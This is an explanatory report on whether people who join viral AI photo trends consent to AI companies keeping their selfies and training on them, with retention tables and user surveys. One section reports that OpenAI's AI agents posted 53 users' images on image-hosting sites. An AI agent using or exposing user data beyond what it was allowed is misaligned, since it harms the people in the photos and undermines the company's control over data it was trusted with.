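# Consent and Facial Data in Viral AI Photo Trends

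## How do photo trends bring faces to AI companies?

In a photo trend, many people upload photos of themselves to an AI tool, enter nearly the same prompt (a typed instruction), and share the results. These trends have recurred since at least 2019, and they bring very large numbers of faces to a handful of companies. Some of those companies also use the uploads to train their AI models, which means adjusting the models by running them on many examples. It is not at all clear that someone who joins a trend to get a funny picture has also agreed to this.

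### The 1980s portraits of September 2026

In September 2026, people in many countries turned selfies into 1980s-style portraits. Semana's *Cómo convertir su foto al estilo de los años 80* (2026) introduced the trend to Colombian readers on 7 September. Emerenciano's *Trend dos anos 80 no ChatGPT* (2026) introduced it to Brazilian readers a few hours later and noted that users didn't need to install another app.

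Joining the 1980s photo trend took a minute or two. *How To Create Your Own 1980s AI Photo Using ChatGPT*, a guide in the Indian daily Free Press Journal, describes logging in to ChatGPT or Google's Gemini, attaching a recent, well-lit photo with the face clearly visible, pasting in a prompt and waiting, usually for less than a minute. Ready-made prompts were in circulation, including one in The News International's *Instagram's ChatGPT '80s photo trend goes viral* (2026) for a family-album snapshot with printed shirts or a simple saree, faded colours and film grain. That prompt includes the instruction "Preserve the subject's exact facial features and skin tone."

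Most of the published prompts include an instruction like this, which explains the results. The model draws a new picture instead of tinting the existing one as an ordinary filter would. It invents the hair, clothes, room and lighting, and only the face has to stay the same. A blurred or half-hidden face gives a poor likeness, so sharp, frontal photos work best. Oslobođenje's *Napravili ste fotografiju iz ChatGPT u stilu 1980-ih* (2026), a reprint of a BBC report in Serbian, quotes an AI ethicist who thinks that, for this reason, these uploads may carry more risk than those on Instagram or a dating app.

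Instagram's "Add Yours" sticker, which invites viewers to answer a post with their own version, did much to spread the trend, and the portraits soon reached TikTok and X. Indian film stars and political parties posted them too. The ruling BJP shared a vintage-style portrait of Narendra Modi, and Congress Sevadal, an arm of the opposition Congress party, shared one of Rahul Gandhi in a brown jacket. By October the BBC reported millions of participants, which is a rough figure. *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026), published by OpenAI on 8 September, puts output at more than 3 billion images a week, but that covers images of every sort, including those people make through other companies' software. The new model announced that day is better at preserving the subjects of a reference photo. This must have helped the trend, though Semana's article came out a day before the announcement.

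Delhi Police warned about the trend on social media: "Looks like nostalgia but it could be a trap." Pavithran reported the warning in *Viral AI 80s photo trend* on 22 September. The police were concerned about fake profiles, blackmail and fraud. They told people to think twice before sending photos to unknown AI tools, and not to click on random links that offer trendy filters.

### From small apps to frontier model providers

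The 1980s portraits followed earlier trends in which people gave apps photos of their faces. Képernyőidő's *Tele lett a közösségi média a 80-as évek fotóival* (2026), a Hungarian account of the trend, goes back to 2019, when the phone app FaceApp used an ageing filter to show people how they might look in old age. In late 2022, Lensa turned batches of selfies into painted "avatars", and some Illinois users later sued its maker. Both were photo apps from small companies, and users had little other contact with them beyond providing pictures.

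OpenAI added a new image generator to ChatGPT in March 2025, and people began asking it to redraw their photos in the hand-drawn style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation company. Reuters' *Ghibli effect* (2025) describes a record surge in users, strained servers and a temporary limit on the feature. Fortune (2025) reported that ChatGPT gained a million sign-ups in one hour at the peak. Business Standard's *'India is now our fastest-growing market', says OpenAI COO on ChatGPT boom* quotes Brad Lightcap, then OpenAI's chief operating officer, as saying that more than 130 million users made over 700 million images in the first week. His count includes all images, so the number made from photos of faces is unknown. The newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer put new sign-ups that week at 100 million, which would suggest that a large share of the people making images were new users.

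In September 2025, a popular prompt for Google's new Gemini image editor, nicknamed Nano Banana, turned a photo of a person into a toy figurine standing on a desk. Android Central's *Google says 'Nano Banana' drove in over 10 million new users* reported a first count from Josh Woodward, a Google vice-president, of 10 million new users and 200 million edited images. A later post by Woodward, which ForkLog reproduces, raised the counts to 23 million new users and 500 million images, with more than half of the new users arriving in four days.

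In the caricature trend of February 2026, users gave ChatGPT a photo and asked for a caricature of themselves and their job "based on everything you know about me" (Mukesh, 2026, *5 Times The ChatGPT AI Caricature Viral Trend Went Horribly Wrong*). ChatGPT took the face from the photo and drew on the user's chat history for the jokes, which did not always work. One educator's caricature showed her with a chainsaw in a classroom. FaceApp's makers could not have run this trend because they had no conversations with users to draw on.

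OpenAI and Google, like Meta, xAI and Anthropic, are frontier model providers, companies that build and run the most capable general AI models. Because a general model can help with almost any task, people share many kinds of information with it, all of which may sit in one account. The ethicist in Oslobođenje emphasizes that users tell chatbots about their work, love lives and interests, and that combining this with a photo makes for a more detailed profile than either would alone. ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users by the end of September 2026, according to IT之家's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026). Rediff's *ChatGPT Image Generation Crosses 1 Billion Milestone In India* (2026) reported in May that users in India alone had made a billion images less than a month after OpenAI released an earlier image model.

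The move to general chatbots also meant that regular users no longer had to decide whether to install a new app. Someone who wanted to try FaceApp's aging filter had to install FaceApp, and could wonder then who was behind it. Regular ChatGPT users had already accepted OpenAI's terms, perhaps years earlier to get help with an essay, and the trend gave them no new reason to look at those terms.

Some critics suspect that the companies want the faces. The same ethicist told the BBC that trends arise because they are useful to generative AI companies. An expert quoted by LADbible said that the action-figure craze of spring 2025 was supplying fresh facial data in bulk, "whether by design or a convenient opportunity". The history of the figurine trend only partly supports this suspicion. Woodward said in Business Insider's *Google Gemini exec says Nano Banana made its app a hit* that an influencer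 in Thailand started the trend, which then spread to Vietnam and Indonesia. Google did promote it. The Gemini account on X invited people to try it with a picture of themselves, and Google's *4 tips for using Nano Banana to create amazing images* included the prompt, with a product manager's selfie as the example. But this is not evidence that Google wanted the photos for training, because a company has reason enough to promote a popular feature if it brings in users, and Woodward said that many of them stayed for other tasks.

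### Scams are a separate danger

Every trend brings warnings, and many of them lump together dangers that have little in common. Al Arabiya's *AI expert warns against latest trend using ChatGPT*, a report on the caricatures, covers photo retention, model training, identity theft, deepfakes and hacked databases within a few paragraphs.

Delhi Police had reason to worry about criminals. OECD's *Google Gemini Nano Banana AI Trend Sparks Privacy and Fraud Risks* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes scammers who set up fake platforms during a craze for Gemini portraits in sarees, and people who lost money. There is less evidence from the Ghibli craze. OECD's *Indian Cyber Crime Alerts Over Ghibli AI Art Misuse* (2025) classes a police warning as a hazard because it described possible harms but no actual case. Mathrubhumi, an Indian news outlet, says established platforms may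 keep photos or train on them within their own policies, but the bigger danger may be unfamiliar apps that promise the latest filter and ask for access to the user's contacts and microphone.

Protecting a photo from criminals and keeping it out of AI training also require different steps. Using only the real ChatGPT avoids the fake apps, but it doesn't determine whether the photo is used for training. Switching training off doesn't stop a blackmailer from copying the finished portrait from Instagram. Consent is harder to judge when a lawful company does roughly what its published terms describe than in cases of fraud, which nobody consents to. The two risks overlap in one way, because a thief who breaks into a company can take only the data it has kept.

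### A photo, a face template and a trained model

People who talk about "handing over your biometrics" often confuse three different things. The first is the photo itself, a file that stores a grid of coloured dots and often hidden data about when, where and with what device someone took it. Anyone who opens the file can see the person.

A face template is a list of numbers that software computes from a face to match it with other images of the same person. Typically, the software finds the face in the picture, straightens it and passes it through a neural network that has learned to produce similar lists for photos of the same person and dissimilar lists for photos of different people. The software then measures the distance between the lists from two photos and reports a match if it is small enough. A company that holds someone's template can search for that person in other pictures without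 using the original photo.

A trained model consists of numerical values, often billions of them, which training adjusts gradually using a huge collection of examples. One selfie changes many of these values by a tiny amount, and its effect mixes with those of the other examples. The model normally has no entry for a particular person that an engineer could look up or remove, although image models can sometimes reproduce pictures from their training data.

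Ali Murat Kırık, a communications professor at Marmara University, says in Anadolu Ajansı's *Sosyal medyadaki fotoğraf akımları biyometrik veri toplama riski taşıyor* that the tools behind these trends process the position of the eyes and the distance between nose and mouth. This comes close to describing a template, but an image generator does not need one. It has to turn the face into numbers, which it uses to redraw the face, not to look anybody up. A company could therefore run an entire photo trend without computing a template for matching. Whether a company computes templates anyway has to be checked case by case.

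The philosopher Carissa Véliz told the BBC that a person can change a stolen password but not a face. Her point applies well to face templates, because a template made from today's selfie may still match the same person years later. It applies less to training, where the difficulty is removing one photo's influence from the trained model.

### What meaningful consent requires

Kırık also reminds users that they do all this by their own consent. Nobody forces them to, but people use the word "consent" for acts of very different weight. Express consent is agreement that a person gives by a distinct act for a stated use, such as ticking a box beside a sentence about training. Implied consent is agreement that others infer from conduct, such as continuing to use a service. Someone who uploads a selfie and asks for a 1980s portrait clearly gives express consent to that use, but gives implied consent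 at best to any further use of the selfie.

Meaningful consent is a stricter notion, and it has four parts.

1. It is informed. The person knows, before uploading, what will happen to the photo.
2. It is specific. Agreement to one purpose does not carry over to another.
3. It is free. The person can refuse one use without losing something that does not depend on it.
4. It is revocable. The person can change their mind later, and the change has an effect.

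The conditions on this list resemble those in law. 商傳媒's *AI 復古照片瘋傳恐洩隱私 上傳圖片淪訓練資料？* (2026) notes that India's data protection act calls for consent that is free, specific, informed and unambiguous, but that users may find it hard to withdraw consent in practice. Whether consent is unambiguous depends largely on whether it is express or implied. Revocability should be a separate condition because a company cannot easily remove a face from its training data.

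Trends put particular strain on the first part. The Free Press Journal guide lists six steps, from choosing an app to sharing the result, and none of them is checking the data settings. One expert says in RNZ's *What's with the AI caricatures taking over social media feeds?*, "When we find it cute or fun, we stop asking hard questions." Trends seem to threaten freedom less. Friends and film stars exert some pressure, but people need a retro portrait or an Instagram sticker far less than a job or medical treatment, so it would be odd to call that pressure coercion. Freedom is in doubt only if a company makes the portrait conditional on agreeing to training.

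The test is arguably too demanding for uses that people expect and that have small consequences. People board buses without reading the conditions of carriage, for example, and nobody thinks they have been wronged. This objection is weaker when a company uses a photo in a way that the person would not have guessed or cannot undo.

### Three permissions in one upload

A single tap on the upload button can seem to give an AI company permission to make the picture, keep the user's photo, and train models on it.

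To make a portrait, the company must receive the user's photo, hold it briefly and run a model on it. Keeping the photo longer is partly for the user's benefit, since the user can return to a saved chat and ask for changes. That benefit does not explain why a company would keep a photo after the user has deleted the chat. Training on the photo benefits the company and perhaps its future customers, but it isn't needed to make the user's portrait.

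The companies' own controls show that permission to make a picture can be separated from permission to train on it. OpenAI told the BBC that users stay in control of their information because they can delete chats or choose a temporary chat that is not used to train its models. Users of consumer accounts can also turn training off and still make pictures. This addresses the worry about freedom, but it does less for the other parts of the test because users must find the opt-out setting and change it. Unless they do, Pavithran explains, OpenAI may use their conversations and uploaded images to improve its models, though not every photo necessarily ends up in training. The company is in effect treating silence as agreement, even though a user may be silent because they have never heard of the setting.

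The caricature prompt is a harder case because its wording seems to give broad permission. A user who asks ChatGPT to use everything it knows has expressly allowed it to consult past conversations, but only for one drawing. That permission does not cover storing the selfie with those conversations afterwards or training on the two together.

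## What do AI companies keep of an uploaded photo, and what do they train on?

AI companies usually keep a selfie long after the user has received the portrait. How long they keep it, who can look at it and whether they train on it depend on the company, the type of account and a few settings. For a selfie uploaded to ChatGPT from a free personal account with default settings, OpenAI describes much of the process in its policies and help pages but leaves several steps unexplained.

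### From upload to portrait

OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), dated 18 May, classes an uploaded image as "Content", the same category as a typed prompt, and has no separate category for faces. With the image, OpenAI also receives the user's internet address, device type, approximate location and the time of the request. The account already holds a name, contact details and a date of birth, so the company can easily connect the face with a person at this stage. OpenAI's guidance on image inputs explains that people can also attach photos on ChatGPT's mobile website before signing in, in which case the company receives the technical data but not the account details.

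ChatGPT keeps an uploaded selfie in the chat, which stays in the account until the user deletes it. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can also save uploaded files separately in an area called Library or Space, and deleting the chat does not delete a file saved there. The finished portrait goes automatically into a gallery, and OpenAI's *Images in ChatGPT* tells users to remove it by deleting the conversation in which they made it. To remove everything, a user may therefore have to delete both the conversation and the separately saved file.

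OpenAI also checks content for illegal or prohibited material. *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists classifiers, which are models that sort content into categories, and hash-matching among the company's tools. A hash is a short code that software computes from a file. If the code matches one on a list of known abuse images, the system can flag the upload before anybody looks at it. In a letter published by the US senator Jeanne Shaheen, OpenAI says that it compares all image uploads with the hash list of Take It Down, a programme of the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, except for customers who meet strict conditions for an exemption. Unlike a face template, a hash of this kind only finds copies of a particular picture, so it would not match a new selfie of the same person. An ordinary retro portrait should pass these checks, although *Transparency & content moderation*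 gives no figures for how often the classifiers flag harmless photos by mistake.

To redraw the face, the model needs the picture as numbers. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* explains in general terms how image models learn the way pixels relate to each other and to captions, but not how ChatGPT encodes one user's selfie or how long the resulting numbers last. Google explains in the questions and answers accompanying its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) that it also applies Google Lens, its image-recognition technology, to pictures uploaded to Gemini to understand what is in them and read any text. OpenAI's privacy policy neither mentions computing a face template from an upload nor rules it out. Whether the numbers a model uses to redraw a face could themselves be biometric data is a legal question.

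OpenAI says in its overview of consumer data that it may use the model's responses to improve its models, as well as the user's prompts, images and files. A portrait generated from a prompt that asks for the subject's exact features is therefore another likeness that OpenAI may train on. If someone uploads one selfie and asks for four versions, OpenAI may train on all five pictures.

### People who may see the photo

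OpenAI lets a limited number of employees and outside contractors view user content to investigate abuse or a security incident, to help a user or fix a fault, to deal with legal matters, or to improve its models. Opting out of training stops only the last of these. OpenAI logs each access and requires privacy training beforehand. It may also send selected content to contractors for annotation, which means labelling it so that a model can learn from it.

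Google's human reviewers see a subset of Gemini chats, but Google doesn't say how large it is. They judge whether the responses were poor, inaccurate or harmful and suggest better ones, which Google uses in training. Google disconnects the chats from the user's account before passing them to outside reviewers. This protects someone who asked about a tax return fairly well, as long as the text contains no names, but it protects someone who asked for a 1980s portrait less, because a reviewer has to look at the user's face to judge the likeness.

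Both companies warn people not to enter sensitive or confidential information that they would not want a reviewer to see. This is sensible advice for text, but someone who wants to keep their face private cannot follow it and still take part in a photo trend.

### From saved chat to trained model

According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* (13 March 2026), the company improves ChatGPT by training it further on people's conversations unless they opt out. OpenAI says it first takes steps to reduce the personal information in the training data. This is usually called de-identification, the removal of details that tie data to a particular person. A Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *OpenAI investigates rogue AI agents after ChatGPT user images leaked*, adds that the process removes names, other contact information and metadata, which normally includes the hidden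 details in a photo file.

OpenAI uses the word "may" throughout these documents and does not explain how it chooses among the billions of images available to it. It might train on a large share of the selfies from a trend or on very few. Users can export their chat history, but OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* describes no way to see which chats went into training.

OpenAI says its trained models do not keep copies of the text, images or sound they learn from, and compares them to a teacher who can explain a subject without having memorized the books. This is a fair description of what usually happens to a single selfie, but it does not hold in every case. OpenAI gives the risk of repeating training data as a reason for removing duplicates, a stage that also appears in its outline of the training process (OpenAI, 2025). A model is more likely to memorize a picture that appears many times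 in its training data, so a selfie uploaded once is at fairly low risk.

Even if a model stores no copies of the photos it was trained on, the company's training data still contains them. OpenAI sets no fixed period for keeping this data. It promises only to keep it no longer than reasonably necessary and to review the need from time to time.

### What the Stanford study found

OpenAI is not unusual in training on its users' chats by default. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford University study, examined the privacy policies of six American developers. The researchers applied the same list of questions to each company's documents to compare what the companies collect and how they use it. They based the questions mainly on the California Consumer Privacy Act, the state's general privacy law.

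All six developers appeared to train on users' chats by default, and some kept them indefinitely. The researchers found that developers may also train on uploaded files and on sensitive information people share in chats, including health and biometric data. The policies often lacked essential information about what the companies do.

A study of policies can show what a company has reserved the right to do, but it cannot establish what happens inside the company. A developer that reserves the right to train on selfies may seldom do so. Still, policies are the only evidence most users could consult before uploading a photo, so gaps in them directly affect whether consent is informed. The main finding also seems to have held a year later, when Barrett (2026) reported in *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* that most major chatbots train on consumer conversations by default.

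### Defaults, opt-outs and retention periods

Anthropic's chatbot Claude fits this description less well than ChatGPT or Gemini. Anthropic (2025) gave existing users until 8 October 2025 to accept new terms and decide whether to allow training. After that date, they had to choose before continuing to use Claude. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* explains what follows from the choice. The table compares the three companies' rules for personal accounts and gives the date of each entry's source.

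| | OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Google (Gemini) | Anthropic (Claude) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training default | On for Free, Plus and Pro accounts (undated help page) | Covers saved chats while "Keep activity" is on (October 2026) | Existing users had to choose (2025) |
| Training opt-out | Switch off "Improve the model for everyone"; applies to new chats (March 2026) | Switch off "Keep activity"; applies to future chats (October 2026) | Switch off model improvement; applies to old and new chats in future training (undated help page) |
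| Retention before deletion | Until the user deletes the chat (May 2026) | 18 months, which the user can change to 3 months, 36 months or no limit (October 2026) | As long as reasonably necessary; users can delete chats at any time (undated help page) |
| Retention after deletion | Up to 30 days, longer for de-identified copies and for security or legal reasons (May 2026) | Up to three years for chats that human reviewers have seen (October 2026) | Up to 30 days in ordinary storage; up to five years for de-identified data in training systems if the user allowed training (undated help page) |
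| Flagged content | Longer than usual, with no fixed period (May 2026) | Longer than usual for security and abuse prevention, with no fixed period (October 2026) | Up to two years for chats and seven for safety scores (undated help page) |
| Human review | For abuse, support, legal matters and, unless the user opts out, training (undated help page) | A subset of chats, for quality and safety (October 2026) | No rule in the retention guide (undated help page) |
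| Business accounts | No training by default (March 2026) | Different terms may apply (October 2026) | Separate retention rules (undated help page) |
| Faces and biometrics | No separate category in the privacy policy (May 2026) | Users should get permission before using other people's faces (October 2026) | No separate rule in the retention guide (undated help page) |

These differences matter most to people who join a trend once and then forget about it. Gemini deletes their saved chats after 18 months by default. ChatGPT keeps saved chats until the user deletes them, which for many people will mean as long as they have the account.

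Deleting a chat may not remove everything in it within 30 days. OpenAI exempts content it has already de-identified and separated from the account for training. If a user uploads a selfie on Monday and deletes the chat on Friday, a training copy OpenAI made on Wednesday remains, and the user has no way of knowing. Google similarly keeps chats that a reviewer has already seen for up to three years, even if the user deletes them.

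The opt-outs also differ in whether they cover earlier uploads. OpenAI promises only to keep new conversations out of training, and Google promises the same for future chats. A person who joins a trend before finding the setting can therefore use it to protect only later selfies, and still has to delete the first one. Anthropic's rule is better for this user, because switching the setting off or deleting a chat also keeps earlier material out of future training. But Anthropic does not remove data from training runs in progress or from models already trained. Revocability, one of the four parts of meaningful consent, is therefore partial at all three companies and depends heavily on how quickly the user acts.

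Giving feedback can undo a user's opt-out from training. If a user who has turned training off gives a ChatGPT response a thumbs-up, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. People joining a photo trend could easily allow this by accident, since they are likely to approve of a flattering portrait and the conversation contains their selfie. When a user with Keep activity off submits feedback, Google also collects up to the last 24 hours of chats, including any uploads, and may keep reviewed material for three years. Anthropic keeps data associated with feedback for five years.

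What users lose by refusing training also varies. ChatGPT users can turn training off and keep their chat history. Gemini controls both with one setting, Keep activity. When users turn it off, new chats no longer appear in their saved activity and some connected apps stop working. They can still make portraits, and Google still holds their chats for 72 hours to run and protect the service. Combining the settings makes refusal less free than it could be, since a company can save chats for users without training on them, as OpenAI's separate switch shows.

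Google uses audio, video and screenshares from Gemini Live, its spoken conversation feature, to improve its services only if users turn that setting on. But it may train on a still photo that someone uploads for a portrait while Keep activity is on. In its *Gemini features in Photos privacy hub*, Google promises not to train generative models outside Google Photos on people's personal data in Photos. Once a user shares a picture from that library with Gemini, Gemini's rules apply and the promise no longer covers the picture, though people who know about the promise could reasonably assume that it does.

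OpenAI trains on content from personal accounts by default, but on content from business accounts only if the organization opts in. An employee who makes a caricature on a company account may therefore have more protection than one who makes it on a personal account. OpenAI's reason for the default is that shared content makes its models more accurate, more capable and safer. These improvements benefit other users too, but they don't show that the people in the photos have agreed to this use.

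None of these documents contains much about faces. The main change is recent and comes from Google. In the March version of its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), Google asked users to get permission before recording other people in a live chat. By October, it was also asking them to get permission before using other people's faces or voices in Gemini. This adds a duty for users but doesn't change how Google itself uses the faces.

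### The 53 images that OpenAI's agents posted

On 25 September 2026, while the 1980s trend was still spreading, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, had posted 53 images from ChatGPT users on image-hosting sites, at unlisted links. "This is not an appropriate use of this data," OpenAI said. Most of the images had come down by then, and the company was working with the hosts to remove the rest. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents*, reported the disclosure the same day, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites*, gives the fullest account of OpenAI's statement.

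The images came from accounts that allowed training. OpenAI says it removes account details before training and then runs the material through a version of its Privacy Filter, software meant to delete names, account numbers and contact information. The company also says it cannot connect the images to the users who uploaded them.

OpenAI would not tell Reuters whether the images showed real people or were AI-generated, or when the agents had posted them. The Brussels Times' *OpenAI admits to posting ChatGPT users' photos online* (2026) adds that it was unclear whether 53 was the number of images or of users, who might each have uploaded several. The leak happened before OpenAI introduced new safeguards in response to an earlier security breach, which became public in July. The pictures therefore probably predate the 1980s portraits, and nobody outside the company can say whether any of them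 came from a photo trend.

Fifty-three images are also very few compared with the billions that people make with OpenAI's models every week, and there is no report of anyone being harmed by the leak. The count could rise, since OpenAI expected its review of the agents' activity to take months. Still, the disclosure is poor evidence that any one user's selfie is likely to leak.

The incident is much better evidence about retention. The agents could post these images only because OpenAI held them as image files where its research systems could reach them. A photo used for training can therefore remain as a file, although people sometimes imagine that nothing is left of it outside the model. Reuters reports that the agents had access because OpenAI uses anonymized user data for part of its training. A user who consents to training therefore also accepts that the company will hold another copy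 of the picture, which has its own security risks.

The disclosure also shows that "allowed training" may not mean a user actively agreed to it. The Brussels Times describes the affected users as having agreed to let OpenAI train on their data. Some may have considered the question and agreed, but training is on by default, so others may never have opened the settings. OpenAI has not said how many made an active choice, and it may not be able to if it cannot tell whose images they were.

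De-identification works less well for selfies than for text. A filter can search a typed conversation for identifying details, which are mostly words, but it may miss some. Three people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that personal information could remain in the data and leak while a model is working. In a selfie, the face itself identifies the person. OpenAI's description of its process does not mention blurring or removing faces, and doing so would make the pictures much less useful for teaching a model to preserve a likeness.

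OpenAI's statement that it cannot link the images to accounts may well be true, but it concerns only the company's own records. If an image was a clear portrait of a real person, a friend who saw it would recognize them, and a stranger could compute a face template from it and search for other pictures of them. In its privacy policy, OpenAI promises not to re-identify data it has de-identified unless the law requires it, but that promise does not bind anyone who finds the picture on another website.

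Cutting the link between training data and accounts protects users from an OpenAI employee who might otherwise look up whose face is in the data. But if the company really cannot tell whose pictures leaked, it cannot warn those people, nor can it return a particular selfie to a user who asks for it. Anthropic promises to leave deleted chats out of future training, which suggests that it can still match training data to chats, at least for a while, though its retention guide does not explain how. A company that keeps such a link can do more for people who change their minds, but the data it holds is also easier to trace to them.

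## Do people who join a trend know what they are agreeing to?

Surveys of chatbot users in general show that many do not know companies may train on what they upload, and most do not know they can refuse. These surveys are the nearest substitute for evidence about photo trends, because no published study seems to have measured what people who joined one understood about training or retention.

### What chatbot users know about training

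The best estimate of how many regular chatbot users know that companies could use their data to improve a model comes from Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*. From 3,270 adults who closely matched the UK population in age, gender and ethnicity, they selected those who used a chatbot at least once a week, and 906 gave usable answers in June and July 2024. Of these, 53.8% did not know that companies could use their data this way, 35.8% did know, and 10.5% believed that companies did not do this. Only 14.1% knew that they could opt out, and 76.5% were not sure.

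In a smaller British survey, *Hoovered up as a data point* (Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues, 2025), 75.8% of 211 people who used a chatbot at least once a month said they had already considered that a company might train on chats. Awareness seems higher here than in Grosse and Ebert's survey, probably in large part because of the wording. Grosse and Ebert asked people about their own data, whereas Malki and colleagues defined model training at the start of the survey and described a case of it before asking whether participants had thought of it, which makes the idea easy to recognize. Fewer participants (28.9%) knew about the opt-out, and only 15 of the 211 had used it.

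Both surveys relied on people to report what they knew. Nirschl, Glas and colleagues (2026) tested people's knowledge in *Chat First, Worry Later*. They gave 224 people in Europe who used ChatGPT at work eleven true-or-false statements about OpenAI's policies and how ChatGPT works. On average, participants judged 36% of the statements correctly. Guessing would get about half right, but participants could also answer "unsure", which counted as wrong, so the low score reflects doubt as well as error. Nine in ten believed the privacy policy guaranteed that their personal information would be anonymized, when it mentioned this only as a possibility. The mistake matters more for a selfie, which is harder to anonymize than most text.

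Nirschl and colleagues appear to have collected their answers in early 2024, and awareness may have grown since, as newspapers now mention training whenever a new trend comes along. But a more recent American survey, *From Awareness to Practice* (Gumusel, Yan and Otenen, 2026), doesn't suggest that people feel well informed. Its 267 participants were chatbot users recruited through social media and acquaintances. On a scale from 1 to 5, they gave an average of 2.38 to the statement that they review a chatbot's privacy policy or terms, and 2.30 to the statement that they feel well informed before starting to use it. About 41% said they were likely to review or adjust their privacy settings after a chat, though people often don't do what they say they intend to. The sample was younger and better educated than the American population, so the averages may not hold nationally.

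Users may be unaware of training partly because it has no visible effect on them. A student in *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026) contrasted ChatGPT with Google, where targeted advertisements make the use of personal data obvious. With ChatGPT, the student said, "it doesn't feel like your data is being used in any particular way."

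### Mistaken beliefs about opting out and deleting

Even people who find the right setting may misunderstand it. Malki and colleagues showed participants an invented settings screen, modelled on those of real chatbots, and asked what switching off training would do. Fifty-four percent correctly answered that the company would stop training on their data in future but the model would keep what it had already learned. Another 36% thought the model would lose what it had learned from them, and 10% thought the switch would do nothing.

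Participants were also too optimistic about deletion. About three-quarters expected the company to erase their chats permanently as soon as they pressed delete, although it usually takes up to 30 days. Forty-three percent expected the model to forget what it had learned from those chats within days. People who believe they can take a photo back have less reason to hesitate before uploading it, so this mistake can make their original consent less informed.

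But some users are suspicious of the companies. In *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026), researchers interviewed 18 women who had asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health. All 18 were unsure about some of the companies' practices, and 15 believed that a company would probably keep copies of anything they deleted. These women had unusual reasons to be wary, since eight also thought their data might reach the government or the police. People who want a funny portrait probably have attitudes closer to those of Malki and colleagues' participants.

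*The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026) examined people who turn to chatbots for emotional support. Of the participants shown a button for deleting a conversation, 46% had used one before, while 14% of those shown a training opt-out had used that kind of setting. People shown the opt-out were also much less willing to use the chatbot than those shown deletion controls. Some did not understand the opt-out, and others seem to have felt betrayed. A company may therefore lose users by displaying the opt-out prominently, which gives it a commercial reason to leave the setting in a menu. The study does not show that any company has left it there for this reason.

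### How people judge the privacy of photos

People say they are very reluctant to give photos to a chatbot. Malki and colleagues asked participants how willing they were to share twelve kinds of information, assuming each was relevant to their task. For personal photos, 69.7% answered "not at all willing" and nobody answered "very willing". Banking details were the only kind participants were less willing to share, and they were far more willing to disclose their medical history or sexual orientation.

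This is hard to reconcile with the millions of selfies people upload during a trend. Grosse and Ebert had already found in 2024 that 28.4% of people who used chatbots in their leisure time uploaded images, though these would have included screenshots and photos of objects as well as faces. Some people may not act on what they tell researchers. Others may think of a "personal photo" as a private one, and not count a selfie that is already on Instagram.

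Many people also seem to think photo privacy is about what other people will see. In *Before, I Asked My Mom, Now I Ask ChatGPT* (2025), a study of blind and partially sighted users, participants described asking AI apps to check the background of a photo before they posted it. One made sure her apartment number was not visible. This was a sensible precaution against strangers on social media, but it required sending the photo to an AI service.

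People also worry about what AI can infer from a picture. For *Through Their Eyes*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 people in China about the personal details that AI models can infer from their photos and videos. Fourteen mentioned location, and one had been "dumbfounded" when a model identified their street from a photo of a pigeon. Eight feared that strangers could use such tools to identify or harass them. Because the researchers asked about inference, the interviews cannot show how these worries compare with worries about training. They do suggest that users become alarmed when they see what a model can do, and users never see this when their photos are used for training.

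Warnings before an upload might help. Fifteen people tried a photo-privacy assistant for *Imago Obscura* (2025), and some learned of risks in their own pictures that they had not considered, such as location data hidden in the file. They also said they felt more motivated to address such risks. It is unclear how long this lasted, or whether they would have welcomed the warnings while trying to keep up with a trend.

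### How far this evidence applies to photo trends

Research on the trends themselves has looked at other questions. *Ghiblified by AI* (Rutecka and Cicha, 2025) analysed press headlines about the Studio Ghibli craze. Montclair State University's *Ghibli AI Trend Social Media Analysis* (2025) measured the mood of social media posts and found that negative posts outnumbered positive ones by at least six to one, although joy was the emotion its software identified most often. People who post about a trend have not necessarily joined it, and a happy post doesn't show whether its writer knows what happens to the photo.

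The findings on training and opt-outs probably apply to existing chatbot users who join a trend, since they use the same products with the same settings, and asking for a portrait does not teach them how training works. The findings may overstate how much people understand if they open an account because of a trend, since Gumusel and colleagues found that people who used chatbots several times a day felt better informed than others. Generalizing across countries is riskier. Trends have drawn huge numbers of people in India, Indonesia and Brazil, while the surveys with the most useful figures come from Britain, continental Europe and the United States.

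### What a trend adds

People who join a trend enjoy the result immediately, while any harm from AI training on their photo would come later and may never happen. Fortune (2025) spoke to a German entrepreneur who turned a photo of his cat into a Ghibli-style picture, "really fell in love with the result" and was thinking of printing it to hang on his wall. Nirschl and colleagues mention two well-known biases that would lead people to neglect possible later harm. Hyperbolic discounting means giving an immediate benefit far more weight than a later one. Optimism bias is the belief that bad things are more likely to happen to other people.

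The playful tone probably matters as well. In experiments published in 2011 as *Strangers on a Plane*, Leslie John, Alessandro Acquisti and George Loewenstein asked people whether they had done embarrassing or illegal things. Participants admitted to more of them on an unprofessional-looking website, with a title along the lines of "How bad are you?", than on a sober university page, although a careful person would trust the unprofessional site less. The effect shrank when the researchers prompted people to think about privacy first. Participants answered questions rather than uploading photos, but the experiments give some reason to think that a joke format makes people less careful about their privacy, and that a timely reminder could make them more careful.

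The social pressure in a trend is mild, but seeing a friend's portrait may also reassure people. If hundreds of acquaintances have uploaded their faces without visible harm, checking the settings can seem fussy. Assuming that uploading is safe for this reason is risky, because those acquaintances probably did not check either.

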